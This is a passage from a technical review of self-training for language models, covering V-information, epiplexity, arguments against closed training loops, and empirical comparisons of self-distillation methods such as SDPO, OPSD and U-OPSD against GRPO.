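$H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in the family can reach without $Z$ as input, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Z)$ is the lowest with $Z$ as input.

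For example, let $Z$ be two fair coin tosses and $Y$ whether they differ. Neither coin alone gives any information about $Y$, so the V-information is 0 for a predictor that can only add up separate evidence from each coin. If a program first compares the coins and gives the predictor the result, the V-information is one bit. The mutual information is one bit in both cases. Training could likewise make information that a model already has easier to use, though V-information doesn't show which kinds of training will do so.

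Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, also ask how much of the data is learnable structure and how much is noise. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data $X$ within a time limit $T$, they pick the one that gives the shortest total description:

$$P^\star = \arg\min_{P\in\mathcal P_T}\Big\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\}.$$

The length of this program, $|P^\star|$, is the epiplexity of the data. The program's expected log loss is the time-bounded entropy, which is the part of the data's information that still looks random to an observer with the same time limit.

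Computation alone can increase both quantities. A pseudorandom generator can stretch 256 random bits into a million. An observer with unlimited time could try every starting value, so the output contains only 256 bits for that observer, but to any fast observer it looks like almost a million random bits. This computation creates only noise, so epiplexity stays close to zero.

Other computations create structure. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the result of 48 steps of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that repeatedly updates by a simple rule. They tested three rules, and the programs that generated the data were about equally short. The models quickly mastered one rule and made no progress on another. On the third, called rule 54, they kept improving with more computation because its patterns were complex but partly predictable.

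Epiplexity helps explain why text that a program computes can be worth learning from, but it doesn't support plain self-training. Finzi and colleagues estimate it roughly as the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss. When a model trains on its own ancestral samples, the expected loss starts at its minimum, so the area is zero. To give the model something to learn, the process that produces the training target has to do more computation than the model does when it answers directly. Finzi and colleagues also warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task.

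Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves a different kind of limit. Lu considers the class of yes-or-no problems that some program can solve with access to a given resource, such as a database. An agent that has only that resource stays within this class, even if it rewrites its own trainer and evaluator. But the definition places no limit on time or memory, so a weak model and a far better successor can both belong to the class. Lu therefore says the result sets no ceiling on practical improvement.

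Another of Lu's examples shows that computation can't replace missing information. An agent has to learn a hidden rule that tests whether the sum of a fixed selection of a number's last three binary digits is odd. The agent asks a teacher about 3, 5 and 6. The answer about 6 follows from the other two, so two of the eight possible rules still fit the answers. More computation can't determine which of them is right, but the agent can find out by asking about the number 1.

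### Zenil's case against closed loops

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that a model can't become ever more intelligent by training on its own output. They start from the decomposition of log loss used earlier, which implies that the best possible successor is an exact copy of the model. If some other objective improves the model, they say, that objective has become part of the system and should be analysed as such.

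The paper first appeared in January 2026. Its current version has a new title and corrects two overly strong claims. One is that every generation needs at least a fixed share of outside data. Suppose round $t$ mixes a share $\alpha_t$ of an outside distribution with the current model's. The model's discrepancy from the outside distribution then shrinks by a factor of $1-\alpha_t$. With $\alpha_t = 1/(t+2)$, the share tends to zero, but only 1% of the discrepancy is left after 99 rounds. With $\alpha_t = 1/(t+2)^2$, the discrepancy never falls below half its initial size. Whether it vanishes therefore depends on the total amount of correction over all the rounds.

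The paper favours methods that search for short programs to explain data, but these are also subject to the data-processing inequality. They may only find more of the information the data already contain.

Zenil and colleagues accept that models can improve by playing chess against themselves or writing proofs for a checker, because the rules lie outside the model. Their harder case is open-ended improvement, where the evaluator has to improve as well. If one model family both proposes and judges the changes, a higher score may only mean that its proposals match its own judgments more closely. Several of the collapses described earlier happened this way.

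Their argument is strongest against plain imitation, where it agrees with the score-function identity. It is weaker against a loop that spends more computation on producing the target than on answering directly, as the current version largely acknowledges. In one of its examples, a prize is in one of $n$ boxes and a learner has time to open $b$ of them. With eight boxes and time to open four, the learner gains 2 of the 3 available bits on average. With more time, the learner would gain the rest, even though the boxes never change.

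How far such gains can go is still disputed. The paper's experiments don't settle this, because they test whether 26 models predict sequences of digits the way an ideal mixture of short programs would.

*AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, another page on Gwern's website, replies to arguments of this kind. It says the data-processing inequality "means much less than meets the eye", because what a learner gets out of data also depends on how much computation it uses. It distinguishes two things that old model outputs can contain besides the model's own knowledge.

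A person who selects among a model's samples adds an outside signal if they know something about quality that the model doesn't. Picking one sample out of 1,024 adds at most $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits, but 100,000 such choices could add as many as a million.

Training samples can also store computation. Games played by the chess program Stockfish contain no facts beyond the rules of chess, but Stockfish had to search to find each move. A network trained on the games can learn to play fairly good chess quickly, without searching. Similarly, a model can write $n$ answers, pick the best and train on it, so that a single answer later comes closer to the best of $n$. This uses no outside signal if the model itself picks the best answer.

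### Using the model's better answers as a target

Self-distillation turns extra computation into a training signal by giving one copy of the model an advantage. The teacher copy sees the prompt $x$ and some extra context $c$, such as a long chain of reasoning. The student copy sees only the prompt. At each token, training pulls the student's distribution $p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})$ towards the teacher's, $p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})$. This breaks the condition that sampling and training use the same context, so the average update is no longer zero. (Simple self-distillation gets its difference from altered sampling instead.)

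Take two arithmetic questions to which the model's quick answers have the usual probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A is correct for one question and B for the other. Suppose that after working through the first question the model answers with probabilities (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), and after the second with (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The average push on the logits is the teacher's probabilities minus the student's:

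| Correct answer | Push on A, B, C |
|---|---|
| A | 0.30, −0.15, −0.15 |
| B | −0.30, 0.40, −0.10 |

The update now depends on which answer is correct, although nobody has supplied a label. The longer reasoning provides this link to correctness, which the quick probabilities lacked. If the reasoning led to a wrong answer, training would make that answer more likely, as Byrnes feared. The gain in each round is also limited, because the update shrinks to zero once the quick answers match those reached by longer reasoning. To improve further, the model must get better at the longer reasoning too.

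A developer can train the student on the teacher's conclusions, as in Byrnes's variant. On-policy self-distillation instead has the student write the answer, then compares the two copies' next-token distributions at every position. This corrects the student at each token, whereas GRPO gives one reward for the whole answer.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of the method, describes the teacher as the same model, better informed. That is true only for some kinds of context:

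| Context that only the teacher sees | Outside signal |
|---|---|
| Reference solution from a dataset | Yes |
| Error message from running the code | Yes |
| The model's own earlier answer, if it passed the tests | Yes, because the tests selected it |
| The model's own most common answer | No |
| A prompt to reason at length | No |

In the last two rows the teacher has done more work but knows nothing new about the world.

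### SDPO and OPSD

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced SDPO, a method for tasks that return more than a pass or fail. The model writes several answers, and the program collects error messages, failed tests and any successful answer to the same question. A teacher copy of the model receives this feedback and re-evaluates the original answer without writing a new one. The loss is the KL divergence from the student's next-token distribution to the teacher's, summed over the answer's tokens.

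In one example, Qwen3-8B has to return all numbers from 1 to $n$ and writes a range that ends at $n+1$. It then receives feedback that it should not include $n$. Given this feedback, the teacher assigns a lower probability to the tokens that caused the mistake and leaves most others almost unchanged. Each possible token effectively gets an advantage equal to the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal.

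Hübotter and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B scored 48.8% on LiveCodeBench v6 with SDPO and 41.2% with an improved GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. Across science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6% over two models. The researchers also applied SDPO at test time to individual, very hard programming questions, where it found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

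Zhao and colleagues introduced OPSD in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*. The method shows the teacher a reference solution. They compare it to a student who reads a worked solution, understands the reasoning and then no longer needs the solution. Both methods assume that the teacher uses its outside signal well.

### When copying the teacher follows the reward

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, prove that one particular teacher would make self-distillation equivalent to the policy gradient. For a single problem with a reward $R$ of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, this teacher is

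$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_\theta(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Here $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The teacher multiplies the probability of every correct answer by one factor and of every wrong answer by a smaller one. With $s(y)=\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)$, the average score over its answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s(y)] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[s(y)] + \frac{e^{1/\beta}-1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[R(y)\,s(y)].$$

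The first term is zero by the score-function identity, so only a positive multiple of the policy gradient remains. The proposition also covers the KL divergence in the other direction, which SDPO uses. For the toy model with B correct and $\beta=1$, the teacher's probabilities are (0.330, 0.538, 0.132). The push is (−0.170, 0.238, −0.068), which is 1.13 times the policy gradient.

A model that has just read one solution may not behave like this teacher. It may favour answers that resemble the solution and penalise correct answers that use a different method. Experiments are needed to determine whether a real teacher comes close enough.

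### Testing SDPO on new problems

Hübotter and colleagues had trained on every problem in LiveCodeBench v6, using half of each problem's tests, and then evaluated on the same problems with the full set of tests. Adhinarta and colleagues instead put half the problems aside. They trained three models for 200 steps, with four random seeds each, and measured the change in accuracy in percentage points:

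| Model | GRPO, new problems | SDPO, new problems | SDPO, training problems with new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 | +18.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 | +17.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 | +16.7 |

SDPO taught the models to write programs that pass unseen tests, but only for problems they had trained on. It also left Qwen3-14B with fewer distinct solutions per problem than GRPO did. SDPO was ahead on the training problems after 80 steps, which is consistent with the original comparison that Hübotter and colleagues made at about that point. On the two Qwen models, GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps.

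None of this counts against using SDPO to search for a solution to one hard problem when the developer doesn't need the result to carry over to other problems.

In science and tool use, models trained with SDPO and GRPO ended up about equally accurate on the kind of task they had trained on, averaging 66.1% and 67.0%. SDPO was clearly better at chemistry, and GRPO at tool use. But training Qwen3-8B with SDPO on any one science subject lowered its average accuracy on the other tasks by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it slightly.

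### What the reference solution contributed to OPSD

Qwen3 models can answer directly or write a long chain of thought first, depending on a setting. In the main OPSD experiments, the teacher had thinking switched on and the student had it switched off. The teacher therefore had two advantages over the student, the reference solution and the long chain of thought.

Adhinarta and colleagues separated them by removing the solution or replacing it with one for a different problem. For Qwen3-8B, the average accuracy on three mathematics competitions was:

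| Teacher's thinking | Solution shown to teacher | Tested with thinking off | Tested with thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| (untrained model) | | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| On | Correct | 33.1% | 65.0% |
| On | None | 44.6% | 65.3% |
| On | For another problem | 33.2% | 65.1% |
| Off | Correct | 19.5% | 64.6% |
| Off | None | 20.4% | 64.5% |
| Off | For another problem | 19.1% | 64.9% |

Showing the teacher the correct solution instead of an irrelevant one made almost no difference, and showing it no solution worked best when the student answered without thinking. This may be because a teacher that sees a solution no longer expresses doubt or backtracks. Adhinarta and colleagues cite earlier findings that this suppresses useful self-correction in the student.

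They present the table as evidence against OPSD's explanation, but the row without a solution also shows that a model can improve through self-training without labels. The model trained on its own text to match its own thinking mode and gained 25 points. Choosing the best checkpoint by test score added a little outside information, but hardly enough to explain a gain that large.

The student learned to do the extra computation while answering, not to reach the answer directly. Across the Qwen models, training with a thinking teacher made the student's answers 2.7 to 5.8 times longer, and the student often produced the marker that ends a block of thinking even though thinking was switched off. With thinking switched on, the model could already do the extra computation, and the gain was only 2.2 points.

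### Comparing the directions of the updates

Adhinarta and colleagues also compared each method's first update with the policy gradient on problems outside the training set. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. A small enough step raises the reward if the similarity is positive and lowers it if the similarity is negative.

On programming, the similarity for Qwen3-8B was 0.121 with GRPO and −0.167 with SDPO. For Qwen3-14B it was 0.070 with GRPO and 0.013 with SDPO, and for Olmo it was 0.422 and 0.062. On mathematics, all 24 versions of OPSD on the Qwen models had negative similarity.

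These measurements are evidence that real teachers differ from the one in the proposition, but they poorly predict the result of a full training run. SDPO's similarity was positive for Olmo, the model whose accuracy on new problems fell most. OPSD with a thinking teacher had a similarity of about −0.16 on Qwen3-8B, yet it greatly improved accuracy with thinking off. A long run can change how a model answers in ways that can't be seen in its first small step.

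### Replacing the reference solution with a majority vote

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) remove the labels from OPSD in *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision*. In their method, U-OPSD, the model writes eight answers to each problem. If at least half agree, the longest agreeing answer replaces the reference solution in the teacher's context. The student then trains on the answers that disagreed. On a sample of 64 problems, 86.7% of the majority answers were correct.

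With thinking switched off, average accuracy on five mathematics tests changed as follows:

| Method | Labels | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | | 41.0% | 43.6% |
| Majority vote as reward (TTRL) | No | 41.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | Yes | 45.9% | 45.4% |
| OPSD | Yes | 46.3% | 52.0% |
| U-OPSD | No | 49.5% | 54.3% |

The same kind of vote helped much more as context than as a reward. When the teacher was shown only the majority's final answer, without the reasoning, the 8B model ended below its starting score. The gain therefore depended on the written reasoning, which fits the idea of stored computation.

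The lead over OPSD is less certain. Li and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best test score out of six, and they have not yet repeated the runs with different seeds. Elsewhere in the paper, another U-OPSD run with apparently the same main settings scored 57.1%. The two runs differ by 2.8 points, which is more than the 2.3-point lead on the 8B model.

Another of their runs gives an accidental estimate of the noise. It required 90% agreement, so all eight answers had to agree. That left no disagreeing answers to train on, so the model should not have changed, but it scored 44.4% instead of 43.6%. Noise and checkpoint selection are therefore unlikely to explain the gain of nearly 11 points.

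The choice of loss also mattered. When Li and colleagues used the same direction of KL divergence as SDPO, answers grew until they reached the length limit, and the share with a readable final answer fell from 99% to 33%. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) proposes OPSA, another label-free method, meant to avoid the overconfidence and falling pass@k that confidence rewards can cause.

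It is still unclear how much the vote contributes. With thinking switched on, U-OPSD raised Qwen3-8B to an average of 65.3% on three competitions. Adhinarta and colleagues reached the same average on those competitions with no solution in the teacher's context.

With thinking off for both copies, the two groups' results conflict. Li and colleagues found that OPSD with correct solutions raised the average on those competitions from 21.5% to 29.4%, while Adhinarta and colleagues saw almost no change. Li and colleagues do not report whether their trained models write longer answers. If the models do, some of the 11-point gain may again come from extra computation at test time, and a fair comparison would give the untrained model the same number of tokens.
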